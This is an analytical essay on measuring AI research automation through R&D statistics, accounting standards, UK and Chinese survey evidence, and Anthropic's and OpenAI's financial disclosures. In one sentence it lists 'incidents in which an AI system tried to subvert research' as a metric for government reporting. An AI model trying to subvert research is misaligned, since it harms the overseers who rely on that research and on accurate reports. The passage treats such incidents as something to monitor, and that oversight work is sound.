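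If a developer pays an outside laboratory $10 million to study a new model architecture and deliver the findings, the laboratory reports $10 million of intramural R&D, and the developer reports the same amount as funding for extramural R&D. If the laboratory's staff instead join the developer's team and work under its managers, the developer reports their cost as its own intramural R&D, and the laboratory leaves that cost out. The developer should also list these people separately from its employees.

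Under the Frascati Manual, a company that rents equipment for research includes the rent in its current costs. If it buys the equipment instead, it reports the full price in the year of purchase and leaves out depreciation (the yearly loss in value), because including it would count the equipment twice.

This timing would distort compute as a share of R&D spending, one of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose. For example, two developers might each pay their researchers $1 billion a year and use identical chips. One buys its chips for $4 billion and keeps them for four years, so compute makes up 80% of its spending in the first year and, leaving aside electricity, nothing in the next three. The other rents its chips for $1 billion a year and reports 50% every year. Compute makes up half of each developer's total spending over the four years, but anyone comparing them in a single year would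 wrongly infer a large difference in automation. Company accounts spread such costs differently, so it is important to state which rules a compute share follows.

Developers also use the same chips for research and for customers. The OECD advises splitting the cost of shared equipment, for instance by the number of research staff who use it relative to all staff, or by the time allotted to research. At a company where agents start most of the jobs, splitting by computing time would still work, but splitting by staff numbers would not.

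Statisticians measure research staff in full-time equivalents as well as headcounts. One full-time equivalent is one person's full working time over a year, so ten people who each spend 30% of their time on research count as three full-time equivalents. This prevents a company from appearing to have a large research effort just because many employees do a little research.

### The £16 billion that the UK survey missed

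The UK measures business research in two ways, and comparing them is a good test of how well the Frascati system works. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveys businesses about the research they perform, and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), records the spending on which companies claim tax relief. Both use the Frascati definition, with a few exceptions. In September 2022 the Office for National Statistics (2022) published a comparison. The survey put business R&D at £26.9 billion in 2020, while the tax records for 2020–21 came to £11.2 billion more. In most countries the survey gives the higher figure, so the UK result suggested that something was wrong.

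The two agencies then compared their records company by company. Companies in both datasets had reported similar amounts to each agency, which is good evidence that the shared definition worked. But many companies appeared only in the tax records. The Office for National Statistics (2022) counted more than 52,000 of them for 2019.

They were missing because the ONS chose the roughly 5,400 businesses it surveyed each year, including those in Northern Ireland, from a list of companies known to do research. It compiled the list from answers to its other business surveys, which covered every company with at least 250 employees but only a random sample of smaller ones. A small company that never received one of those surveys could not get on the list.

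This method had hardly changed since the 1980s, when large companies may have done most business research. But spending claimed under the tax scheme for small and medium-sized firms rose from £6.5 billion in 2015–16 to £15.7 billion in 2020–21. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Spotlight on quality assessment* (2024) attributes the growth in research at smaller firms to more generous tax relief from 2015.

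The ONS couldn't go back and survey the missing businesses, so it scaled up the answers it had. It calculated a factor for each combination of product group and company size:

uplift factor = estimated R&D businesses on the national business register ÷ estimated R&D businesses on the survey's list

For software developers with fewer than 100 employees, the factor was 11.7, so the ONS estimated that there were nearly twelve such businesses for each one on its list. For pharmaceutical companies of the same size, it was 1.1. The method works only if the missing businesses do about as much research on average as the listed ones, which the ONS checked using tax records.

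These factors raised the estimate for 2020 from £26.9 billion to about £43.0 billion, an increase of 60%. Science|Business' *Controversy intensifies over UK R&D tax relief* (November 2022) reported that further revisions to the data brought the increase to £17.1 billion.

The ONS also checked the new total against a separate estimate. It added the spending of companies found only in the tax records to the old survey figure, then subtracted the amounts for finance companies, research abroad, and erroneous or fraudulent claims. This estimate was somewhat lower than the new total, as the ONS had expected, since about 30% of businesses that did research in 2021 didn't plan to claim tax relief or weren't sure.

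The growth rates are less reliable than the total. The ONS applied the factors to 2018 and then used the old survey's growth rates to calculate the other years, because the pandemic had reduced response rates in 2019 and 2020. This method would be correct if the survey had missed the same proportion of research every year, but the missing share was probably growing, since claims from smaller firms more than doubled in five years. Growth rates calculated from the revised series would therefore keep some of the old error.

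The Office for National Statistics has since redesigned the survey. It says the survey now includes the 400 largest research performers in the tax records and the 400 largest from the previous year's survey, and draws the rest of its sample at random from the business register. *UK R&D may be worth far more than currently estimated* (Cyprus Mail, 2024) reported that the number of responding businesses rose to 38,500.

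Under the new method, figures from 2022 onwards are comparable with one another. The Office for National Statistics' *Business enterprise research and development, UK* warns that, except for the UK totals, they aren't directly comparable with earlier years. The whole-economy tables in the ONS's *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* now start in 2022. The ONS keeps the older figures on its website, but without the official accreditation that the new ones carry. It therefore gave up some comparability over time to measure the level of spending more accurately.

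After more than fifty years of a common definition, one large economy could still miss over a third of its business research. The OECD leaves countries some freedom in choosing whom to survey, and the UK's method differed from others that the ONS examined. Rankings based on the old figures would have placed the UK too low. Cyprus Mail adds that the UK's improved position depends on other countries not finding similar gaps.

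AI developers are few and easy to find, so a survey of them is unlikely to miss thousands of companies. But a developer that rates automation from its work records could make the same mistake internally by missing work that leaves no record. The ONS found its error because a second agency had collected data for another purpose. A developer's payroll, chip purchases and cloud bills could provide a similar check on its research figures.

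### When companies have a reason to relabel

The UK survey missed some research, whereas a study of Chinese companies found that some of the spending they called research wasn't research.

China gives substantial tax cuts to companies whose ratio of R&D spending to sales exceeds a threshold. Daniel Yi Xu, an economist at Duke University, told Impactful Research (2021) that the study began in 2016, when two colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai showed him that the ratios Chinese manufacturers reported were concentrated at 3%, 4% and 5%. These were the thresholds for large, medium and small companies respectively.

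A threshold gives companies just below it a strong incentive to report more R&D. If the threshold is 3% of sales, a company with sales of 100 million yuan and R&D of 2.8 million needs only another 200,000 yuan of R&D to qualify. It could hire another researcher, or it could reclassify 200,000 yuan of office costs as research, which would be cheaper but would produce no knowledge.

In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of each was happening, using administrative tax data and differences in the incentives the policy created. They found that reported R&D increased significantly, partly because companies had relabelled other expenses, including administrative costs, according to their earlier summary (2017). They then fitted a model of companies' choices to the data and estimated that relabelling accounted for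 24.2% of reported R&D, which would make the reported total about a third higher than the real one.

The 24.2% depends on the model, because an invoice doesn't show whether the company would have called the expense research without the tax cut. The concentration at the thresholds is simpler and needs no model. Together they are strong evidence that a definition isn't enough when money depends on how spending is classified, because companies apply the definition themselves.

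AI acceleration figures may soon have consequences of this kind. If a law imposed extra duties on developers whose automation share passed 50%, a developer at 51% could reclassify a few tasks from "leads" to "collaborates". A company seeking investors might be tempted to move tasks the other way. Chen and colleagues could detect such behaviour because they had data on many companies. With only five developers, a reported 49% could be manipulated or accurate, and only someone with access to the underlying records could tell which.

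### Agents in a system that counts people

Frascati personnel figures count only people. Research done by an AI agent appears instead in the spending figures, as rent for computing power or payment for a service.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 full-time researchers, each costing $500,000 a year, for a total of $50 million. If 40 of them leave and agents take over their work for $20 million a year, the laboratory's spending and research stay the same, but its personnel figure falls by 40%. If the agents cost only $2 million, spending also falls, to $32 million. Both standard measures, spending and personnel, would then show a shrinking research effort even though the amount of research had not changed.

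The manual's wording creates a further problem. The OECD says that "a human input is inherent to creativity in R&D" and requires every R&D project to have a contribution from a researcher. This rule separates original work from routine changes, and it caused no problem while only people could have original ideas. Read literally today, it would exclude a project that an AI system conceived and carried out alone. As a developer approached full automation, more of its work would drop out of the statistics at the time when governments most wanted to know about it.

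Changing the rule to accept a contribution from "a researcher or an AI system doing a researcher's work" would fix the definition but not settle what unit to use. OpenAI's agent-workday resembles a full-time equivalent, but how much an agent does in an hour depends on its hardware. Faster chips could halve the time an agent needs for a job, which would halve the agent-workdays counted for the same work. People also differ in how much they get done in an hour, but new hardware doesn't make all of a country's researchers twice as fast.

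Even if the units worked, Frascati statistics would not measure acceleration, because the OECD treats R&D as an input. Linking inputs to results requires a separate study. Chen and colleagues also did this, estimating that doubling R&D would raise a company's productivity by 9%. A similar estimate for AI would need many more companies or many more years of data than anyone has.

### A task list for AI research

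The Frascati criteria separate research from other work, but they don't show which parts of research AI has taken over. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposes a standard list of tasks to record this. Economists use O*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations and the tasks each involves, to estimate which jobs AI might affect. Its entry for computer and information research scientists has only 15 tasks, and one of them, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, describes almost everything an AI researcher does.

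Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories. The category "Run", for example, covers monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large clusters healthy, and keeping models running reliably for users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It also considered arranging the list by stage of training, but work such as writing experiment code would then have appeared several times.

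The authors rated each task on the 0-to-5 scale that Anthropic later used for its index. They suggest developers could use the list to survey their researchers, sort records of AI use, or describe in a common vocabulary where a new model helps. They call the ratings "quite subjective" and invite corrections.

The list would improve comparability because two developers could report on the same tasks. But it covers more than the OECD's definition of R&D. For example, it includes keeping a released model running for users, which would normally count as routine maintenance rather than R&D under the Frascati rules. A developer that reported a share of all the tasks would get a different figure from one that first removed the tasks that aren't R&D. Either method could work, as long as every developer used the same one.

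Turning the list into a single share also requires weights. If AI leads three of ten tasks, its share is 30%. Splitting one of those three into three smaller tasks raises the share to five of twelve, or 42%, even though the work hasn't changed. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them avoids this, but a task's weight then shrinks as AI takes it over. Using fixed weights, based on hours from a year before AI took over much of the work, would avoid both problems, although statisticians would need to update the weights as new tasks appeared.

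New tasks may be the harder problem. Epoch AI notes that AI systems may never need to write summaries for one another as people do, and might make progress in ways unlike human research. A list of human tasks would then miss much of what mattered.

### Headcount, time and computing power

Chan and colleagues propose several metrics that resemble Frascati statistics. For example, developers would report the number and seniority of their AI researchers by team, leaving out people who build products on top of existing models. This group is narrower than OpenAI's research organisation, which includes project managers. Either a fall or a rise in headcount could indicate automation. While some tasks still need people, AI can make each person more valuable, so a developer may hire more of them until it automates the last of those tasks. Hiring also depends on funding and the labour market.

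They also propose tracking how researchers spend their time, using software that classifies what is on their screens. Developers would report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity, such as writing code or reviewing AI-generated work. A shift from writing code to reviewing it would be good evidence that automation had changed the job. Developers could also use the data to calculate proper full-time equivalents, based on how much of each person's week went on research. Like Anthropic's work records, though, the software would miss time spent thinking away from a screen, and employees may object to being watched.

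A breakdown of computing power by activity is the metric best suited to agents, because it counts their work directly in a unit that doesn't depend on staff numbers. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift compute towards inference that a company runs for its own use. The breakdown would still need a rule for comparing chips of different speeds, and it would show how much computing the agents did but not how much of it was useful.

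Chan and colleagues consider four metrics promising for confidential or industry-wide reporting to governments: the distribution of compute, compute's share of spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert research.

### Why a total for five companies can reveal one of them

Statistics offices ask companies for information that competitors would like to have, so they promise to keep individual answers confidential. Publishing only totals usually protects those answers, but not when a few companies account for most of a total. Offices therefore withhold such totals, which is called suppression.

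If five developers spent $100 million, $60 million, $6 million, $3 million and $1 million on safety research, the published total would be $170 million. The second-largest developer could subtract its own $60 million and learn that the largest spent at most $110 million, 10% above the true figure. To prevent this, a statistics office might withhold the total. It might then have to withhold other totals too, because anyone who had the totals for all technology companies and for technology companies other than AI developers could subtract one from the other to find the missing number.

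Averages carry the same risk, and the risk to developers that keep their figures private grows as others voluntarily publish theirs. If three of four developers have published automation shares of 20%, 26% and 35%, and a government announces an average of 30% for all four, anyone can work out that the fourth reported 39%.

With so few companies, a government could publish broad ranges, or release exact totals after a delay that makes them less useful to competitors. Developers could also agree to let it publish their individual figures. Otherwise, officials could analyze the data and release only their conclusions. The ONS and HMRC did something similar when they securely shared the records of individual companies and published the causes of the gap. A government could learn a lot this way about whether research was speeding up, although outside researchers would have to trust its conclusions.

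## Research spending in company accounts: one activity, two sets of rules

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts, and auditors check the annual ones. A developer's research spending may therefore be the most carefully checked figure about its research that outsiders can get. But accountants count research spending for a different purpose than statisticians who use the Frascati Manual do. Accountants need to decide which year's profit the spending should be deducted from, and the two main sets of accounting rules give different answers.

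### When research becomes an asset

A company that expenses a cost subtracts all of it from that year's profit. If it capitalises the cost instead, it records an asset and subtracts the cost gradually over the years it expects to use the asset.

The IASB covers research in IAS 38, its standard on intangible assets. Research, in this standard, is original and planned investigation aimed at new scientific or technical knowledge, and companies must expense all of it. Development is the use of such knowledge to plan or design something new or substantially improved, before commercial production or use begins. A company must capitalise development costs once it can demonstrate all of the following:

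- Finishing the asset is technically feasible.
- The company intends to finish it and to use or sell it.
- The company is able to use or sell it.
- The asset will probably bring economic benefits, for example because there is a market for it.
- The company has the technical, financial and other resources to finish it.
- The company can reliably measure what it spends on the development.

A company that can't separate a project's research phase from its development phase must treat all the spending as research. It also can't go back and capitalise costs from earlier years, even if the project later succeeds.

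Several of these conditions depend on what managers intend and expect, so managers have some discretion even though the rule is formally compulsory. They can wait longer to judge a project feasible if they would rather expense it, or do so sooner if they need a better profit this year. An auditor can challenge an implausible forecast but will find it harder to challenge a merely optimistic one.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the US rules, gives managers much less discretion. Under its standard ASC 730, companies expense nearly all research and development costs, including the pay of research staff, as they incur them. The main exception is equipment that the company could also use for something else. The company capitalises this equipment and counts the yearly depreciation as a research cost while researchers use it.

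Because of this exception, a developer that reports $4 billion of chips in a single year under the Frascati rules would report $1 billion a year for four years in its US accounts, if it could also use the chips to serve customers. Its compute share would then be as steady as that of a developer that rents.

### Software has rules of its own

US companies follow separate rules for software, which vary with how customers get it. A company that sells or licenses copies expenses the work until it has established technological feasibility, usually with a detailed design or a working model, and then capitalises further costs until release. Software that customers can use only over the internet generally falls under the rules for internal-use software. If developers treat their models as software, a model that customers download and one they use through a website could come under different rules,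 even if the research was identical.

The FASB amended the internal-use software rules in September 2025. The old rules divided a project into stages and required companies to capitalise most costs of the middle one. These stages no longer suited programmers who design, write and test in short cycles. Under the new rules, a company starts capitalising when management has authorised and committed to funding the project and it is probable that the company will complete the software and use it as intended. Companies must apply the amendment in financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, and may adopt it earlier.

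Under the amendment, completion isn't probable while there is significant uncertainty about the development. One sign of such uncertainty is that the software has novel or unproven features that the company hasn't yet shown to work through coding and testing. Novelty and uncertainty are also two of the Frascati criteria, so the work that statisticians most clearly count as research is also the work that US companies are least likely to capitalise.

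### The same 100 under both rules

Suppose a developer spends 100 on research and development in a year. Of this, 30 meets the six conditions in IAS 38, and the company writes it off over five years, starting at once. In the first year it expenses the other 70 plus a fifth of the 30:

70 + 30/5 = 76

Under ASC 730, the charge is 100. For the same work and spending, the company reports a research cost 24% lower under the international rules.

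If the company keeps spending 100 a year, its charge under IAS 38 rises to 82, 88, 94 and finally 100, as it adds the write-offs from earlier years. Someone looking only at the charge would think research had grown by almost a third over four years, when spending hadn't changed. If spending doubles every year, which is closer to an AI developer's position, the charge settles at about 82% of the year's spending.

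Managers' judgement can change the figure by a similar amount. If they decided that 50 met the conditions instead of 30, the first-year charge would be 50 + 10 = 60.

The choice of rule can also distort compute's share of research spending, which Chan and colleagues suggest using to track automation. Suppose that 60 of the 100 goes on compute and 40 on staff, and that the 30 that qualifies as development is all compute for a final training run. Compute then makes up 60% of the charge under US rules but 47% (36 of 76) under IAS 38. A reader might conclude that the company reporting under IAS 38 relied more on people.

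Readers can correct for most of the difference between the two sets of rules if a company publishes the separate amounts. German carmakers such as Volkswagen and BMW report their total research spending, the amount they capitalised and the amount they wrote off, so readers can work out what they spent in the year. An AI developer could report the same amounts separately for compute and staff.

The US rule leaves less to judgement, but it requires a company to treat a hopeless project and a nearly finished product in the same way, so its accounts hide the difference. The IASB's rule can reveal that difference if managers apply it honestly. For AI acceleration figures, I think the US approach is the safer model to start from, since nobody has a long record of audited judgements to rely on.

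### One company, two research totals

Accounts and Frascati statistics would differ even if every company expensed all its research spending. A company's accounts cover the whole group, wherever its laboratories are, while national statistics cover research performed in one country. Under ASC 730, a company also leaves out of its research expense any research it does for a customer under contract, and usually reports it as cost of revenue instead. Under the Frascati rules, whoever performs the research reports it, regardless of who pays.

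The table shows a US developer with a laboratory in London. The amounts are invented, and the company capitalises nothing.

| Research | Amount | In the group's US accounts | In US Frascati statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, in the US | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Its own, in London | 40 | 40 | 0 (the UK counts it) |
| In the US, for a paying customer | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bought from an outside laboratory | 5 | 5 | 0 (the laboratory reports it) |
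| Total | 115 | 105 | 70 |

Both totals are correct. The US Census Bureau handles the difference by starting its business research survey from the company's accounts. It asks companies for their worldwide research expense as the accounting rules define it, then asks how much of that work they did in the US. It asks separately about research that others paid for. A company can check its first answer against its published accounts, and statisticians can see how the company got from that answer to its domestic figure.

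Companies also differ in what they include with research spending. Amazon reports a line called "technology and infrastructure", which combines research with the upkeep of its online stores and some of the cost of its computing infrastructure. Anyone who ranks companies by research spending must either use this line, which is too broad, or leave out one of the world's largest technology companies.

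### Companies that leave the line blank

Some companies report no research figure. US companies must disclose their research expense if it is large enough to matter to investors, but managers have considerable discretion over what counts as research and what is large enough. In the databases that economists use, a blank is different from a reported zero, but many economists have filled the blanks with zeros.

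Ping-Sheng Koh and David Reeb tested this habit in *Missing R&D* (2015). They matched companies' accounts to patent records, because a company that does no research should rarely receive a patent. Of the companies that left research spending blank, 10.5% had applied for and received patents, about 14 times the share among companies that reported zero, which was under 1%. A reported zero therefore seems reliable, but companies that leave the figure blank are often doing research.

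Patents are an imperfect test. A company may have earned a patent through work too small to disclose, and many companies keep inventions secret instead of patenting them, which would make 10.5% too low.

Koh and Reeb also used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced all its clients to find new auditors for reasons unrelated to their research. The change of auditor affected whether companies left research spending blank, which suggests that some blanks reflect how managers and auditors chose to report rather than an absence of research.

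The Chinese manufacturers that Chen and colleagues studied reported other costs as research to get a tax cut. The companies that Koh and Reeb studied did the opposite, perhaps because they had no tax cut to gain and didn't want competitors to know what they were spending. AI developers have reasons to do either. A government collecting automation shares should therefore keep separate codes for "none", "not measured" and "withheld", so that nobody averages blanks in as zeros.

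### What happened when countries adopted the same standards

The European Union required listed companies to use IFRS in their group accounts from 2005, and many other countries did the same around that time. This let researchers test whether common rules make accounts more comparable.

*Are IFRS-based and US GAAP-based accounting amounts comparable?* (2012), by Mary Barth, Wayne Landsman and colleagues, compared companies outside the US with similar US companies, before and after the non-US companies switched to IFRS. If two accounting systems are comparable, companies with the same economic results should report similar numbers. Nobody can observe economic results directly, so the study used share prices and returns instead.

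The companies' figures became more comparable with those of US companies after the switch, even though the US companies kept their own rules. Significant differences remained, and comparability was greater in countries with strong enforcement.

Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz tried to separate the effects of the standards from those of enforcement in *Mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement* (2013). They measured liquidity, or how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price, which tends to improve when investors trust the information they have. Earlier studies had found that liquidity rose when countries adopted IFRS, and many people credited the new standards.

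Christensen, Hail and Leuz found that the gains were limited to five European countries that made substantive changes to enforcement at about the time they adopted IFRS. Countries that adopted IFRS without such changes benefited little, even if their legal systems were already strong. Companies that faced the new enforcement but didn't switch standards had similar gains to companies that switched.

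Liquidity doesn't directly measure comparability, and investors may have valued stricter enforcement because it made each company's accounts more reliable, whether or not they were easier to compare. So the second study doesn't show that common standards are useless, but it does make it hard to believe that writing a standard is most of the work. If developers agreed on a definition of tasks that AI "leads" and each applied it with nobody checking, the two studies give reason to expect some improvement, but much less than the shared wording would suggest.

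### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic is the first of the two companies to file public accounts. On 26 October it submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must file before they can sell shares to the public. By December it had raised $81 billion in the biggest public offering ever, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

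OpenAI announced in June that it too had confidentially submitted a registration statement, but it may not list until next year (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). The writer Ed Zitron has already made its audited 2025 accounts public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, on the blog capefearadvisors, gives costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, and says the Financial Times verified the document.

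Anthropic sorts its costs under three main headings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Cost of revenue covers running Claude for paying customers. Research and development is mostly compute for training and for research into new models, plus Anthropic's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud platforms take for reselling Claude.

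Anthropic records its own use of Claude under research, which is the right place for the cost of agents that work on the next model. But if an agent drafts a contract for the legal department and Anthropic records that cost as research too, its reported research spending will rise as the rest of the company automates.

Compute in the first half of 2026 was divided roughly as follows. The outlet estimated the amounts for free access and for training, research and internal use.

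| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Research compute therefore grew about fivefold in a year, and its share of the total rose from about half to two thirds. That growth is in dollars and includes training runs as well as any work that agents took over from people, so it can't be used to measure automation.

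The split also depends on judgement. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, as Tom's Hardware notes, doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. If it reclassified 5% of the total, about $450 million, from serving customers to research, its research compute cost would rise by 7.5%, and the share of revenue left after serving costs would go from 85% to 88%. Investors like a high margin, so a company in this position has a reason to count doubtful cases as research. Its overall profit or loss would stay the same, so a check on the total wouldn't reveal the change.

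Anthropic's third quarter illustrates how prices can affect compute's share of spending. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $18.8 billion of the company's $34.5 billion in operating expenses over the first nine months of the year, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.9 billion in compute and infrastructure costs for the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for that quarter, so compute's share was about 56%, up from 53% in the first half.

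About $5 billion of that compute came under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If the short-term price was one and a half times the long-term price, buying the same compute on long-term contracts would have brought the share down to about 52%, turning the rise into a slight fall. Another $2 billion of the quarter's expenses were charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without them, and at the prices Anthropic actually paid, the share would have been about 64%. AI would have done the same amount of research in either case.

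These percentages cover the whole company, while Chan and colleagues' metric covers only research. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is even harder because the available figures classify costs differently. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, or 58%, on compute and infrastructure in 2025. For OpenAI, capefearadvisors reports that close to half of all costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. That share leaves out the compute OpenAI buys elsewhere and may include payments to Microsoft for other things.

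In its amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic also warns investors that it may "imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it wrote for itself (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Securities law gives Anthropic a strong reason not to mislead investors about this. But the warning is among the risk factors, not in the financial statements, so no accounting standard defines the term and the auditor's opinion doesn't cover it.

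## Company-defined measures and the duty to reconcile them

Companies publish many figures that no accounting standard defines. The most common is an adjusted profit, which leaves out costs that managers consider unusual. Managers choose what to leave out, so two companies can use the same name for different calculations, much as AI developers do with their research figures. Regulators and standard-setters let a company publish its own measure if it also publishes the nearest standard figure and a reconciliation, which lists each difference between the two.

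### Regulation G

Around 2000, many US companies led their press releases with "pro forma" profits that looked better than their official profits, which follow US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). In December 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, warned that antifraud law applied to pro forma figures too, according to Deloitte's *Overview and History of the SEC's Guidance on Non-GAAP Measures and Metrics*. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Free Writings' *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2025) says the act aimed to end misleading pro forma figures and make pro forma results easier to compare with GAAP results. The SEC adopted Regulation G in 2003.

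A company applies the rule in three steps:

1. It checks whether its figure is a "non-GAAP" measure, for example because it leaves out amounts that the nearest GAAP figure includes.
2. It identifies the most directly comparable GAAP figure. For EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), this is net income and not operating income, as Cooley's *Non-GAAP Financial Metrics and Disclosures* (2025) explains. Operating income already leaves out interest and tax, so a bridge that started there wouldn't show them.
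3. It publishes the GAAP figure and a reconciliation in numbers. For forecasts, the SEC's *Regulation G* requires numbers only if the company can get them without unreasonable effort.

Companies must also give the GAAP figure equal or greater prominence in documents they file with the SEC, under the rule reproduced in Deloitte's *Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)*.

Here is how a reconciliation works for two invented companies that both report an adjusted operating profit of $500 million.

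| $ million | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit | 500 | 500 |
| Pay in shares | −200 | Already deducted |
| Closing an office | −30 | −30 |
| Gain on selling a building | None | +50 |
| Operating profit | 270 | 520 |

The headline figures are equal, but B's operating profit is almost twice A's. Readers can also use the bridge to build a third measure. If they regard pay in shares as an ordinary cost but the office closure as a one-off, they can subtract only the $200 million of share pay from A's headline figure and compare the resulting $300 million with B's $500 million.

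Two studies from 2008 suggest that the SEC's rules changed what companies published. In one, *The Impact of the SEC's Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures*, Frank Heflin and Charles Hsu found that companies reported adjusted earnings somewhat less often afterwards. The earnings they reported were also less likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts, so some companies had probably been choosing their adjustments to reach the forecast.

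*SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, by Kalin Kolev, Carol Marquardt and Sarah McVay, examines which costs companies excluded from adjusted earnings. A genuine one-off cost shouldn't help to predict later profits. By this test, exclusions improved after the SEC intervened, and the companies that stopped reporting adjusted earnings had been making worse exclusions than the others. But the quality of "special items", the category for one-off costs such as restructuring, declined. Managers probably moved recurring costs into this category because it looked the most respectable.

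Both studies compare the years before and after the rules. Sarbanes-Oxley and the accounting scandals that led to it changed many other things in those years, so the reconciliation duty may explain only part of the improvement.

### Segments as managers see them

Investors in a company with several businesses want to know how each is doing. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 8 Operating Segments* (IFRS 8) and its US counterpart, ASC 280, divide the company into segments based on its internal reports. Accountants call this the management approach.

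Under IFRS 8, a company identifies its "chief operating decision maker", often the chief executive, and lists the parts of the business whose results this person regularly reviews when allocating resources. It reports separately on each part that has at least 10% of the combined revenue, profit or assets, and adds smaller parts until it has covered 75% of its revenue. For each one, it publishes the profit figure that the decision maker uses, even if the company calculates profit differently in its accounts. Then it reconciles the total of these figures to the whole company's profit and describes every material difference.

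This approach is cheap because the figures already exist. It also discourages flattering figures, since managers would have to run the business on them. But it makes companies harder to compare. Suppose two AI companies each spend $2 billion on a training run that serves both a chatbot and a cloud business. One company charges the run to head office and the other splits it equally between the two businesses. The first company's chatbot will look $1 billion more profitable, even if the chatbots are identical. Two of the IASB's thirteen members voted against IFRS 8, partly because it doesn't define segment profit.

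When a company reorganises, it must restate its earlier segment figures unless the information is unavailable and would cost too much to develop. If it doesn't restate them, it must generally report the current year on both the old basis and the new one. Alphabet, Google's parent company, restated its figures in 2023 when it moved the costs of its AI laboratory DeepMind out of its "Other Bets" segment and into central costs. Without the restatement, Other Bets' losses would have appeared to fall suddenly.

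Restated figures can also separate the effect of a new rule from real change. When US companies adopted the management approach in the late 1990s, they restated the last year they had reported under the old rule. Both reports covered the same results, so the difference between them came from the rule. *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring* (Philip Berger and Rebecca Hann, 2003) used these restatements and found that the new rule led companies to report more segments and more detailed information.

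IFRS 8 has no exemption for companies that fear helping their competitors. AI developers would probably ask for one.

### IFRS 18 brings the bridge into the audited accounts

Reconciling a company's own measure requires a standard figure to compare it with, and until recently the international rules didn't define operating profit. The IFRS Foundation explains that it replaced the older standard, IAS 1, because it required no specific subtotals of this kind, so companies calculated them differently. When the IASB examined 100 companies, more than 60 reported an operating profit, and between them they used at least nine definitions.

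IFRS 18, which the IASB issued in April 2024, defines operating profit as the total of all income and expenses in the operating category (wording from the Australian Accounting Standards Board's version, AASB 2024). The standard applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027. The European Union has adopted it with the same start date and requires companies to apply it retrospectively, according to XBRL International's *EU officially adopts IFRS 18* (2026).

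The standard also covers "management-defined performance measures". These are subtotals of income and expenses that a company uses in public, outside its accounts, to give management's view of the whole company's performance, and that the standards don't already specify. For each measure, the company must explain in a note:

- what the measure shows about performance, and why managers find it useful;
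- how the company calculates it;
- how it connects to the nearest standard subtotal, including the tax effect of each adjustment.

The note must also warn that other companies' measures with similar names may not be comparable. If the company changes, adds or drops a measure, it must explain the change and give its reasons. It must also restate the earlier figures unless that is impracticable, as IFRScommunity's *Presentation and Disclosure of Management-Defined Performance Measures (MPMs)* sets out. Regulation G doesn't require an audit of the adjusted figures in a press release, but auditors check this note because it is part of the financial statements.

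The IFRS Foundation's *Illustrative Examples on IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* include an example note for a fictional manufacturer, XYZ Group, with an operating profit of 57,000 (in thousands of an invented currency). The company adds back 6,100 for assets that lost value and 3,800 for restructuring, then subtracts a gain of 1,800 from selling property, which gives an adjusted profit of 65,100. Adjusted profit rose 14.6% over the year, while operating profit rose 10%.

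XYZ says it adjusts only for items that it doesn't expect to recur for several years. Yet it wrote down research and development assets by 1,500 in one year and by 1,600 in the next, and added back both amounts. A reader can see this in the reconciliation, but not from the headline figure alone, and can then reverse the adjustment.

### Adjusting for something that didn't happen

Measuring acceleration requires a counterfactual baseline, as do some financial measures that accountants have recently argued about. In 2026 the committee that interprets IFRS considered whether a management-defined measure could include income and expenses that a company has never recorded and never will. The IFRS Foundation's *Management-defined Performance Measures* (2026), a staff paper for the committee, gives the example of net profit "excluding the effects of a major crisis". To calculate it, a company removes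 some costs of the crisis and adds the income it thinks it would otherwise have earned.

The staff concluded that such a measure could qualify, and the committee tentatively agreed. They reasoned that the note has to represent management's view faithfully, but that the company needn't show that this view is a good picture of its performance. An auditor of the note can therefore confirm that managers believe the company would have earned another $100 million, and that they have explained their calculation, without endorsing the $100 million.

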